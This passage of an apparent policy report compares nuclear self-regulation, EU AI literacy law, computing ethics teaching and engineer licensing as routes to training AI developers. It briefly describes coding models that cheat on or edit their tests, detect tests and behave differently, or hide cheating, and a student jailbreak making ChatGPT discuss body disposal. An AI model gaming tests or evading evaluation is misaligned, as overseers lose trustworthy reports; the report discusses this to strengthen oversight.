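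INPO also inspects each plant as a whole about every two years, with a team of around 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other companies who join for that inspection only. They spend two weeks on site, watch operators in the simulator, and take useful ideas back to their own plants.

The board can put a weak training programme on probation, or withdraw accreditation over major deficiencies. Neither step means the company has broken the law, because the board's standards are meant to be higher than the legal minimum. NRC staff then read INPO's report and decide whether the problems affect safety. If they do, the NRC can retest the operators, inspect the training, or ask the company to justify running the plant. A company that loses accreditation must show the NRC that its training still meets legal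 requirements, and inspectors keep checking until it regains accreditation.

### Why companies complied

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed every operator that an accident at one badly run plant could ruin the others. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites Joseph Rees's history of the industry after the accident, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which found that the companies had operated in isolation before the accident and came together partly because of the threat from unsafe companies among them.

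INPO relies on chief executives' concern for their reputations. At an annual conference, its president takes them into a private room and reveals every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. In 2011, about 40% of plants had a 1 and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must immediately explain it to the others. A 5 means the plant has to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

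Grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the companies own jointly, covers damage and decontamination at their plants and charges less for those with top grades. It also requires a company that leaves INPO to show how it will replace INPO's oversight, though no company had ever tried to leave.

These grades cover the whole plant, not just training. Degree accreditors can't put as much pressure on a computing department. If it teaches ethics badly, it doesn't pay more for insurance, and its head doesn't have to explain the failure to the heads of rival departments.

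In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept during their shifts. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the company's response did not satisfy it. INPO's concerns led the NRC to order the plant to shut down, and an industry panel then condemned the company's plan to restart it. By 1988 several top executives had lost their jobs because of the criticism. The Deepwater Horizon commission treats this episode as the moment when INPO won respect. The process took more than three years and depended on a regulator that could close the plant.

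The threat of government rules seems to have mattered for training too. In January 1983 a new law required the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training within a year. When NRC staff proposed a binding rule in 1984, the industry objected that companies would then aim only for the legal minimum. The commissioners voted 3–2 for a policy statement instead. In 1985 they endorsed INPO's accreditation and promised to issue no new training rules for two years if the industry carried it out. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set tight deadlines and said companies that missed them would be named publicly. By early 1986 INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites.

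Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued in court that the law required more than a policy statement, and won in 1990. The resulting 1993 rule, 10 CFR 50.120, requires the systems approach for jobs such as shift supervisor, electrician and mechanic. Control room operators also need individual licences under separate rules. The NRC's commissioners had unanimously rejected a more prescriptive draft because they feared it would disrupt programmes they thought were working. The final version let companies comply through INPO's accreditation, and the NRC expected no changes to accredited programmes.

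Accreditation had mostly spread before the 1993 rule, so the rule did not cause the spread. But the companies built their programmes while Congress was demanding action and the regulator was holding a rule in reserve, so they did not accredit their training purely by choice in the 1980s.

### A better record with several possible causes

In August 2010 INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, gave the oil spill commission figures on the industry's improvement, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In the 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by 2010 the average reactor had no such shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. (The commission's report applies this factor to "radiation accident rates", which appears to be a mistake.) A typical reactor's output rose from 63% of the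 maximum possible to 91%.

Training probably helped. An operator who has practised a fault in the simulator should be less likely to make it worse, and a mechanic who knows the job can finish sooner and spend less time near radiation. But many automatic shutdowns start with faulty equipment, and companies were also replacing equipment and redesigning control rooms. Regulation tightened as well. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the accident with more rules and stronger enforcement, until Congress turned against them in the 1990s. From the late 1990s, companies that specialised in running reactors bought many plants from local utilities. The new owners often sold power at market prices, so an unplanned shutdown cost them money directly.

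The figures also can't separate the effect of INPO's accreditation of training from the effects of its inspections and its sharing of lessons between plants. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there was no group of similar plants outside it. Researchers could partly get around this by comparing plants accredited in 1984 or 1985 with those accredited later. If training made the difference, shutdowns caused by human error should have fallen first at the plants accredited first, with less change in shutdowns caused by broken parts. The best-run plants may have applied early, though, so the researchers would need several years of data from before accreditation.

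The absence of another meltdown in the United States is even weaker evidence. Lochbaum writes that better training "certainly contributes" to this absence, which is plausible, but one accident before the reforms is far too little data to estimate how many would have happened without them.

### Objections to self-policing

Victor Gilinsky, one of the two commissioners who voted against the 1984 decision, thought the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members". The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. In 2010 INPO's budget was $99 million, nearly all of its influence came through company executives, and many of its inspectors would later return to the companies they had inspected.

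Because the nuclear industry funds INPO, INPO can match industry salaries and hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect. Government agencies often struggle to do this.

Secrecy is a harder problem. INPO gives a plant's results only to chief executives and site managers, though it tells the NRC about serious problems. When the NRC reviews a programme on probation, its inspection report covers any safety issues but leaves out the programme's accreditation status. Secrecy may make employees more willing to admit mistakes, but it also keeps people living near a plant from learning that its training is on probation.

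The NRC reduces the risk of lenient reviews by sending observers with INPO's teams and to the accrediting board's meetings, as it explains in *Task HF2*. It also inspects training directly when a plant's performance suggests a problem. The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that self-policing should supplement government regulation, not replace it. As a warning, it cited a voluntary American programme that from 2004 left investment banks to assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it four years later.

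### What AI developers have in common with nuclear operators

A serious accident at one AI company could subject all of them to public anger and new laws, so frontier developers share some of the risk that united nuclear operators. Frontier work is also concentrated in so few companies that their chief executives could easily meet in one room. AI companies are not a close community, but there is some reason for hope because, by Rees's account, the nuclear companies weren't one before their accident either.

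Most nuclear utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share methods without losing customers. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and guard how they train their models. The Deepwater Horizon commission saw similar obstacles in the oil industry, where companies worried that cooperating would expose trade secrets or break competition law. Ellis gave a talk at Stanford titled *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, with a subtitle about why the model works and why it can't be replicated.

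The larger difference is that the NRC can close a plant, while no federal law requires an American developer to have a licence before training a model. An insurer could supply some of the missing pressure, but only if losing cover would be costly for developers.

The training method would transfer more easily. A developer could list the tasks in which its engineers might create or miss misaligned behaviour, such as setting up the automatic tests that a coding model will train on. It could then teach engineers to check whether the model can edit those tests, and have an outsider watch them do it on a real project. The developer would need to revise the list often, because models and training methods change much faster than reactors do. Even INPO, after forty years of accreditation, has not yet developed a programme for new types of reactor, according to the NRC's 2026 draft.

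### The European duty to train staff

The European Union already has a law about what AI companies teach their staff. Since February 2025, Article 4 of its AI Act has applied to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them at work. The original text required both to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

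In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies, and the final amendment keeps a weaker one. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

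Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that companies need no standard course, outside certificate or regular check by the authorities. It recommends keeping training records, since a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of a company's duty of care if someone is harmed. Deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring and policing, face more specific training requirements. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for such systems until December 2027.

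A company could meet Article 4 without teaching anyone to test a model for misaligned behaviour. The Act defines AI literacy as the ability to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty covers people who operate and use AI systems on a company's behalf. The amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 4 therefore probably does not cover engineers while they are training a new model, when they have the best chance of noticing that it has learned to cheat.

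## Required ethics teaching in computing degrees and research training

Many people who will build machine learning systems already have to study some ethics. Accredited computing degrees must cover it, and American universities with federal research grants must train research students in responsible conduct. Short courses often change what students say about ethics, at least for a few months. There is much less evidence that they change what people do, partly because few researchers have looked.

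Studies of this teaching measure students' attitudes, knowledge, judgement and behaviour. Suppose students learn that a coding model may pass its tests by cheating. To measure attitudes, researchers could ask whether students think this matters and feel able to deal with it. To measure knowledge, they could ask students to explain how models cheat. To measure judgement, they could describe a model with a suspiciously high score and ask students what they would do. Behaviour is whether students check their own models two years later without being reminded, which they might not do even if they did well on the other three measures.

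### What the accreditors ask for

ABET's criteria for computing degrees include a student outcome on professional responsibility and ethical judgement, and a required topic on the effects of computing on society. ABET sets no hours for either, so one department could teach a full semester on the ethics of AI while another gives a few lectures on privacy.

In 2023–24 the outcome also required graduates to take account of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. ABET has since removed those words, much as the LCME removed teaching about unequal health care from its standards for medical schools.

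In the United Kingdom, the British Computer Society requires accredited degrees to cover legal, social, ethical and professional issues. Students must learn to recognise these issues in computing and follow appropriate professional practice. A department can teach this material in a separate module or within other modules. The society's general requirement does not mention misaligned behaviour, so a degree could meet it without covering the subject.

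### How many degrees require an ethics course

In *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'*, Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked up the computer science degree requirements of 250 universities, 148 from a world top-200 list and 102 other American research universities. They counted only courses whose main subject was the ethics, law, policy or social effects of computing.

| | US public | US private | Outside the US |
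|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 106 | 39 | 105 |
| Ethics course required | 45% | 26% | 24% |
| Offered but not required | 20% | 38% | 14% |
| Not offered | 35% | 36% | 62% |

Across both types of American university, 58 of 145 degrees (40%) required an ethics course. Highly ranked departments were less likely to offer a computing ethics course. Of the 26 American universities in the world top 100, 14 offered none, compared with 5 of the 17 ranked between 100 and 200.

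These figures understate how much ethics students encounter because they leave out general engineering ethics courses and ethics taught inside technical courses. In *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) also counted ethics taught inside other courses. They took a random sample of 100 American programmes, including some at small colleges that earlier surveys had missed, and found that 55% required some computing ethics.

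Unlike Weichert and colleagues, Barkhuff and Zegura compared accredited degrees with unaccredited ones. They call ABET accreditation a major driver of ethics requirements. That is plausible, since ABET requires ethics teaching, but departments that already value ethics may also be more willing to seek accreditation. A comparison at one date cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Accreditation seems at least to stop departments from leaving ethics out entirely. Quinn (2006) surveyed accredited computer science departments and found that 55% met the ethics standard with their own course, 30% covered ethics within other computing courses, and 15% sent students to another department, usually philosophy. But many American departments do not have accreditation. Only 83 of the 199 degrees in *An Analysis of the Math Requirements of 199 CS BS/BA Degrees* (2024) had it.

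If the same share of programmes in Barkhuff and Zegura's sample were accredited, and all of those required ethics, about a fifth of the unaccredited programmes would also have to require it to bring the total to 55%. This rough estimate combines two different samples, but it suggests a large gap between accredited and unaccredited programmes.

Students who take a required ethics course may still never hear about ethics in a machine learning class. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites an earlier study that found ethics content in only 12% of technical machine learning courses.

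### Ethics modules inside technical courses

Several universities now put short ethics modules into programming, data and AI courses. For example, a philosopher might teach one or two sessions of a machine learning course on what would make a hiring algorithm fair. This takes up less of the timetable than a new course, and computing lecturers don't have to teach a subject they don't know well. It may also help students see ethics as part of technical work. Erin Cech blamed the separation of the two for engineering students' declining concern for the public.

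Harvard has one of the best-known programmes. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the programme's pilot, 85% of students agreed that the ethics lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues it discussed. Some Harvard students were already keen on the subject. According to *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), two of the university's electives combining computing and ethics each received 140 to 150 applications for 24 to 36 places. The 85% figure shows that students liked the lecture, but it does not measure whether they learned anything from it.

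The University of Toronto's first evaluation, in 2021, compared students in two different courses, each a second course in programming. Students in one course took two ethics modules on pandemic contact-tracing apps, in which they had to argue for the interests of an assigned group, such as health workers or people especially worried about privacy. The comparison group took the other course, which had no ethics modules. At the start and end of the study, both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them.

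Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary of the Toronto paper, reports that the average survey score rose from 28.1 to 32.4 out of 42 among the 217 students who took the modules, and from 27.9 to 28.2 among the 624 who did not. The extra gain of about four points is fairly large, roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The university did not assign students to courses at random, and the two groups differed in some ways, but their nearly equal starting scores make the comparison more convincing. The results are good evidence of a change in attitude, but the survey did not test whether students could recognise an ethical problem.

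A second Toronto study, published in 2023, looked at students who encountered modules in several courses. Abdalla and colleagues report that scores fell between terms and returned to their earlier level after another module. Several modules in one term did no more for students' confidence than one. The University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page concludes that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough. That is encouraging for departments with crowded timetables, but if gains fade between terms, they will probably also fade once graduates are at work, unless employers provide reminders.

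In autumn 2021, Northeastern University tried similar modules, each at most two class periods long, in five computing courses, including machine learning and the foundations of AI. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data for *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Students rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5 before and after the module, and 189 gave usable answers both times.

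Three of the four attitudes moved significantly in the intended direction. The largest change was in agreement that technology design involves values at several points, which rose from 3.87 to 4.21. Agreement that every legal design choice is morally permissible fell from 1.80 to 1.61.

The study had no comparison group, but it included a check question that the module should not have affected. Students reported how sure they had been, before coming to Northeastern, that they wanted to major in computing. The average answer still rose by 0.08 points. Agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice rose by the same amount, so the teaching may not have caused that change. The two larger changes remained significant after Kopec and colleagues compared them with the check question.

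Students also said the module had made them better at noticing ethical problems (an average of 4.13 out of 5) and more motivated to address them at work (4.03). They mostly did not think it had made them better programmers (2.58), which suggests they were not just agreeing with everything. But these ratings are still students' opinions of their own ability. To measure the ability itself, the university would have had to give students a design with a hidden problem and see who found it.

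### A module on AI policy

*The AI Policy Module* (Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that came closer to teaching alignment. It ran for three lectures, nearly four hours in all, in a graduate course on computing ethics. Students discussed biased algorithms, compared AI policy in the United States, China and the European Union, and looked at how companies restrict what their models will say.

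Forty-four students answered a survey before the module and 30 answered one afterwards. Responses to six of the 14 statements about attitudes and confidence changed by a statistically significant amount. Worry about the ethical effects of current AI rose from 3.66 to 4.10 out of 5. Students agreed more strongly that governments and companies should do more to protect society from AI, but they also agreed slightly more that the government already regulated AI adequately, which is hard to reconcile with the first change.

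Students became more confident about discussing AI regulation with their friends. Their confidence in applying ethical principles to their own AI work, which is much closer to what an employer would need, did not change significantly.

Even the six changes are less certain than they look. At least 14 students who answered the first survey did not answer the second, and they may have been less interested. The statistical test also treated the pre-module average as exact, although it came from only 44 people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The survey had no comparison group and no later follow-up.

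The homework may be more useful to course designers than the survey. Groups of two or three students could either jailbreak a model (trick it into breaking its own rules) or make a model without such rules follow an ethical principle. All 18 groups chose to jailbreak. One persuaded ChatGPT to play a serial killer under questioning and compare ways of disposing of a body.

The groups also had to propose a policy to prevent the harm. Many wrote little more than that the model should not give such answers, though some suggested technical measures such as filtering its output or training it against known attacks. Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues think students avoided the alignment option because it was harder, and suggest giving them more help with it or keeping it for technical courses. An accreditor that wants students to reduce misaligned behaviour, and not just provoke it, would need to give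 them time and technical preparation that a general ethics course may lack.

### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

Professional bodies often try to influence conduct by publishing a code. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

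Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. For each of 11 short cases, on topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting wrongdoing, participants then chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Many of the cases came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online.

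The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any case. Excluding students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually detect only differences of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points or more. In one case about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who saw the code and 50% of the others chose the same action, but this gap was not significant given the number of comparisons. The control group had also been reminded that ethics matters, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to that reminder. It found no sign that it does, and it did not test whether a course on the code would help.

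One case resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Forty-two of the 105 professionals said they would write the test-evading software, including 43% of those who had seen the code of ethics and 38% of those who had not. A coding model that detects its tests and behaves differently during them is doing something similar, so it is worrying that so many experienced developers were willing to write such software.

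None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who didn't mention it. Learning about real disasters may influence decisions more than reading principles does. But the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow such news may already be more careful.

The experiment was a conceptual replication, which tests an earlier study's question with new materials and participants. The original study, by Cleek and Leonard, gave business students a corporate code and also found no significant effect. Other studies outside computing have found fewer unethical choices where a code was present, so the wider evidence is mixed.

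There is little sign that whole courses improve judgement either. Berry's *Ethics Test Results Before and After Ethics Training*, an undated abstract for a talk, reports that students on a computers-and-society course did no better on an ethics test after the teaching, and that in some ways their answers were slightly more expedient. The abstract gives no sample size, so it deserves little weight. In a 2022 study that Abdalla and colleagues summarise, few students on a computing ethics course used the ethical theories they had learned to work through imaginary dilemmas.

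### What students do afterwards

*Teaching Ethics in Computing*, by Brown, Xie and colleagues, reviews 100 papers published up to 2022 on ethics teaching in computing courses. Abdalla and colleagues cite it for the point that only a few studies have observed students using what they learned in realistic situations.

The University of Toronto compares students who took its ethics modules with a control group, both in the classroom and on work placements, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* page. A 2024 paper reports signs that the modules helped students recognise and handle ethical issues at work, and led them to learn more on their own. The students reported these effects themselves, so they may have credited the modules with decisions they would have made anyway.

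*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 464 American computing students and professionals, conducted on a website for paid surveys. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident that they could deal with ethical issues and that workplaces would respond to complaints. Among people who had met an ethical problem at work, those with more of either kind of confidence were more likely to have acted on the problem.

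The survey cannot show that the courses led people to act. Acting on a problem could make people more confident, and people who already care about ethics may choose the courses. Padiyath and colleagues asked about both courses and action, but did not report whether people who had taken a course were more likely to act. That comparison would have been more direct, though self-selection could still have affected it.

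People who had taken an ethics course were also somewhat more likely to believe that technology can solve any problem, or that the right techniques can always correct a biased dataset. Padiyath and colleagues worry that courses may present ethical problems as technical puzzles. This lesson could be harmful in alignment work, because an engineer who expects every fix to work may not check whether a model has stopped cheating or just learned to hide it.

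Abdalla and colleagues studied how computing students decide where to apply for jobs, a decision most students actually face. They surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities with some required ethics teaching. Respondents ranked six considerations and could add their own. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.3, and ethical concerns came last of the six, at 5.0.

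The survey then showed respondents any conflict between their stated concerns and the companies they had applied to. Someone worried about military uses of their work, for example, might have applied to a company with military contracts. Only 55% of those with such a conflict said it made them less likely to apply there. Many of the others needed the money, thought every large company did something similar, or expected someone else to take the job if they didn't.

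These answers show that many students who have had ordinary ethics teaching are still willing to set their concerns aside for a good job, and they may do the same when a manager wants to release a model. The answers do not show that the teaching failed, because there was no comparison group of students without it, who might have cared even less. A low rank for ethics means that students put other things first, not that they ignore it. The sample was also small, and volunteers may differ from other students.

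Respondents also underestimated how much their peers cared. While 22% felt strong concern about working for a company known to violate privacy, only 1% thought that was the typical view in their field. An engineer who wrongly believes that nobody else is worried has less reason to speak up. An instructor could correct this belief with little effort by surveying the class and showing everyone the results.

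### Research ethics training tied to federal grants

ABET does not accredit doctoral degrees, so its ethics requirement misses many of the researchers who develop new machine learning methods. American research funders require ethics training for some of them. Since January 2010, a university applying for a research grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) has had to certify that it has a plan to train the students and postdoctoral researchers on the grant in the responsible conduct of research. A 2022 law extended the requirement to faculty and other senior staff from July 2023 and added mentoring and research security to the training.

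The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has required ethics teaching on its training grants since 1990. Trainees need at least eight hours of instruction, much of it in live discussion, and must repeat it at each career stage and at least every four years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has a looser rule, which sets no minimum hours and leaves the form of the training to the university. The NSF funds far more computer science than the NIH does, so most machine learning students with federal money probably come under the looser rule.

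Universities used this freedom much as engineering departments used ABET's. Phillips and colleagues (2018) examined the plans of 108 research universities and found that students could satisfy 82% of them with online courses alone. Only 1% of the universities varied the content by discipline, so a student training language models would usually have seen the same material as one studying soil. A university needed a plan to certify its grant applications, but the rule did not require it to show that the training worked.

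Two reviews combine the results of evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences. Antes and colleagues (2009) found a modest overall benefit across 26 evaluations. Watts and colleagues (2017) covered 66 studies with about 10,000 participants and found larger benefits, with better results from more recent courses. The studies mostly measured knowledge, attitudes, moral reasoning or decisions about written cases, often soon after the course ended, and none of these is a measure of research conduct.

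Antes and colleagues also found that separate seminars did better than ethics teaching inside existing courses. This conflicts with the trend in computing towards modules in technical courses, but it fits with chemical engineering, where departments that required a separate safety course expected more of students. The seminars may have done better only because they lasted longer. The more successful programmes used real cases and gave participants practice in making decisions, which is hard to do with online slides.

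Ordinary courses may do worse than the ones researchers choose to evaluate. Antes and colleagues (2010) tested researchers on realistic cases before and after they took existing courses on responsible conduct at American universities. They found no overall improvement in judgement, and answers got worse on some measures.

Evidence on misconduct itself is scarce. Anderson and colleagues (2007) surveyed more than 3,000 scientists with NIH funding about their training and their own questionable behaviour, such as careless handling of data. Ethics training was not consistently associated with better behaviour. Scientists whose mentors had discussed ethics tended to report less questionable behaviour, but those whose mentors had taught them how to survive in the field tended to report more. People may not admit to misconduct even in an anonymous survey, and mentors may treat students differently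 when they already distrust them. Still, the mentoring results fit the medical evidence that trainees learn from how the people above them behave.

Official misconduct cases are too rare to show whether the training works. The federal office that oversees health research makes about ten findings a year, and that number depends as much on universities' willingness to investigate as on researchers' honesty. A better study would train randomly chosen laboratories first, then have outsiders check a sample of data and code from every laboratory in the study for undisclosed changes or missing results. This would be unusually practical in machine learning, because much of the work is already stored in systems that record every edit.

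This training would also need to cover different material to help with alignment. Federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and courses usually add topics such as authorship and conflicts of interest. A doctoral student who reports a high score, unaware that the model got it by exploiting a flaw in the test, has broken none of these rules. Universities could add that case to their NSF training without waiting for an accreditor, because the NSF leaves the content largely to them.

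## Licensing software and AI engineers

American medical schools can't ignore their accreditor, because in most states only graduates of an accredited school can get a licence to practise. Computing departments don't face this pressure. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but few people applied, mainly because almost nobody needed the licence. A more recent proposal would require a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. This could give the accreditors of AI degrees much more power, but no American legislature seems to be considering the proposal.

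### The software engineering exam

In the United States, state boards license engineers. The model law promoted by NSPE, the society for licensed engineers, requires an ABET-accredited degree, four years of experience, references from other licensed engineers and two exams, the first on fundamentals and the second on the candidate's branch of engineering.

In June 1998, Texas became the first state to add software engineering as a licensed branch of engineering. Its board asked two professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, to help design an exam. In May 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. According to the ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, the council withdrew a year later from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

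The council explained its position in *Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM. The Texas board wanted to protect public safety, but nobody knew how to write a test that would show whether someone could produce safe programs. An engineer can check a building against a building code, but there was no equivalent code for programs. The council also feared that the ACM's help would lead the public to think the problem had been solved. Some of its advisers disagreed. They expected licensing to come anyway and thought the ACM should help shape it.

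An ACM task force on safety-critical software also found practical obstacles, which its chairs described in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM). The fundamentals exam included thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which few computing students learn. The task force knew of no ABET-accredited software engineering degree in the country. Updating an exam typically took three years, and every question had to be multiple choice because candidates had legally challenged subjective marking. *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (Parnas, 2002) takes the opposite view, arguing that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in aircraft and medical devices, so the reasons for licensing other engineers applied to the people who wrote it.

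Texas went ahead without the ACM. Four years later, two Rice University professors wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". They had expected it to give accreditors more power, because a Texas licence was very hard to get without an accredited degree and students who wanted to keep the option open would push universities to seek accreditation. But in four years no student had asked them about licensing or accreditation, and their graduates could get software jobs without a licence or an accredited degree.

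Supporters kept trying, and from 2007 NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies worked with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the national exams. Ten state boards wrote in support of a software exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Candidates first sat the exam in 2013.

By early 2018, a total of 81 candidates had taken the software engineering PE exam over five sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Its board considered the low numbers and the chances of raising them, and decided in February 2018 to end the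 software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

Tim Miller, who ran the exams, told NSPE that few people with software engineering degrees were taking even the fundamentals exam, and that it was "tough to get people to take the exam" when state boards weren't regulating the profession. IEEE-USA also blamed the fundamentals exam itself, because many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. That was a real obstacle, but the lack of any need for a licence seems the better explanation, since people who needed one would have learned subjects such as thermodynamics to pass.

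### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers employed by companies, whatever their branch, can work without a licence under what is known as the industrial exemption. The Texas Occupations Code's *Section 1001.057. Employee of Private Corporation or Business Entity* (2019) exempts a company's full-time employees when their work relates only to "research, development, design, fabrication, production" and similar activities. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts 53 states and territories with licensing exemptions of some kind.

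Licences are common only where the law demands them. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers had one, because state agencies require a licensed engineer to approve the designs of roads and many buildings. The figure for electrical engineers was 10%. Even in construction, only the engineer who approves the design needs a licence.

Because of the exemption, the Texas software licence had little effect. It applied to consultants but not to employees of companies that made safety-critical systems, and those employees wrote nearly all the software that could kill someone. The Texas experience is good evidence that an optional licence changes very little, but much weaker evidence about a compulsory one, which nobody has tried for software in the United States.

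NSPE wants states to abolish these exemptions. Its *Licensure Exemptions*, last revised in 2023, argues that the public is safest when someone in the chain of decisions has an overriding duty to safety. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, supported the industrial exemption but said it would reconsider if most states made it easier for an engineer licensed in one state to practise in another.

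Frontier developers train their models mostly with their own employees. If a state added "AI engineering" to its list of branches and kept the exemption, hardly any of those people would need the licence.

### Sharma's proposal for a compulsory licence

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposed a compulsory licence for AI engineers in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and developed the idea in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma blames much of the harm from AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Under the proposal, only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. Sharma would prefer a single federal licensing board that includes both engineers and members of the public to fifty state boards.

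AI degrees would have to cover safety, security and ethics, which Sharma says very few require. The 2023 essay refers to "academic requirements at accredited universities", but proposes letting the board decide whether applicants need a particular degree, an exam or some years of experience. Accreditors would have roughly the power that medical accreditors have if the board required an accredited degree. If passing an exam were enough, a university could ignore accreditors and teach to the exam.

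Licensed engineers would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these is the manual that psychiatrists use for diagnosis, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing. Sharma calls existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison. AI methods change so fast that standards written over six years would probably be out of date when published, so the board would need to start with something shorter. Experts would also have to agree enough for the board to write any standards.

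Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the rules. A tribunal could then impose a fine, order more training, or suspend or revoke the licence. People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice.

Large teams build AI systems, so it can be hard to say who was at fault. Sharma draws on the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change and assumed someone else would check it. The American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer who seals a final design is responsible for every part of the structure. Sharma would similarly hold the person who approves an AI product responsible for all the work on it, from choosing the data to testing the finished system.

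Such a rule gives one person a strong reason to check everyone's work, but engineers already had seals when the walkway collapsed in 1981.

### Refusing an unsafe order

Sharma also thinks a licence would help engineers stand up to their employers. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to release a coding model before anyone has checked whether it cheats on its tests. Today the manager can overrule the engineer's objection or give the job to someone else. If a professional standard required the check, the engineer could reply that skipping it would be malpractice and might end their career. The company would also have a reason to back down, since Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

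This argument depends on the licence being compulsory, so that every qualified replacement would risk the same punishment. If it were optional, the manager could turn to an unlicensed colleague. Sharma adds that engineers could take their licences to another company, or use them to reassure investors in a new one, so they would depend less on a single employer.

Licensing also depends on a clear standard. An engineer who can point to a written rule against releasing an unchecked model is in a much stronger position than one who can only cite a general duty to do no harm. Engineers would also have to believe that the board might punish them. Sharma concedes that medical boards are short of money and often fail to enforce their own standards, and suggests funding the AI board generously and giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

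No study seems to have directly tested whether a licence makes engineers more willing to refuse unethical work. McNamara and colleagues asked developers whether they would write software to evade an emissions test. Researchers could easily repeat that experiment and tell half the participants that they could lose a licence for writing the software. Fewer of that half would probably agree, though an imaginary job is much easier to risk than a real one.

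### Choi's doubts about a professional standard

In an ordinary negligence case, the jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may decide that a whole industry has been careless. But in a malpractice case, the jury normally asks only whether the defendant followed an accepted practice in the field, even if most colleagues reject it. Lawyers call this the customary care standard.

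Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that an occupation should get this special treatment if it meets three conditions:

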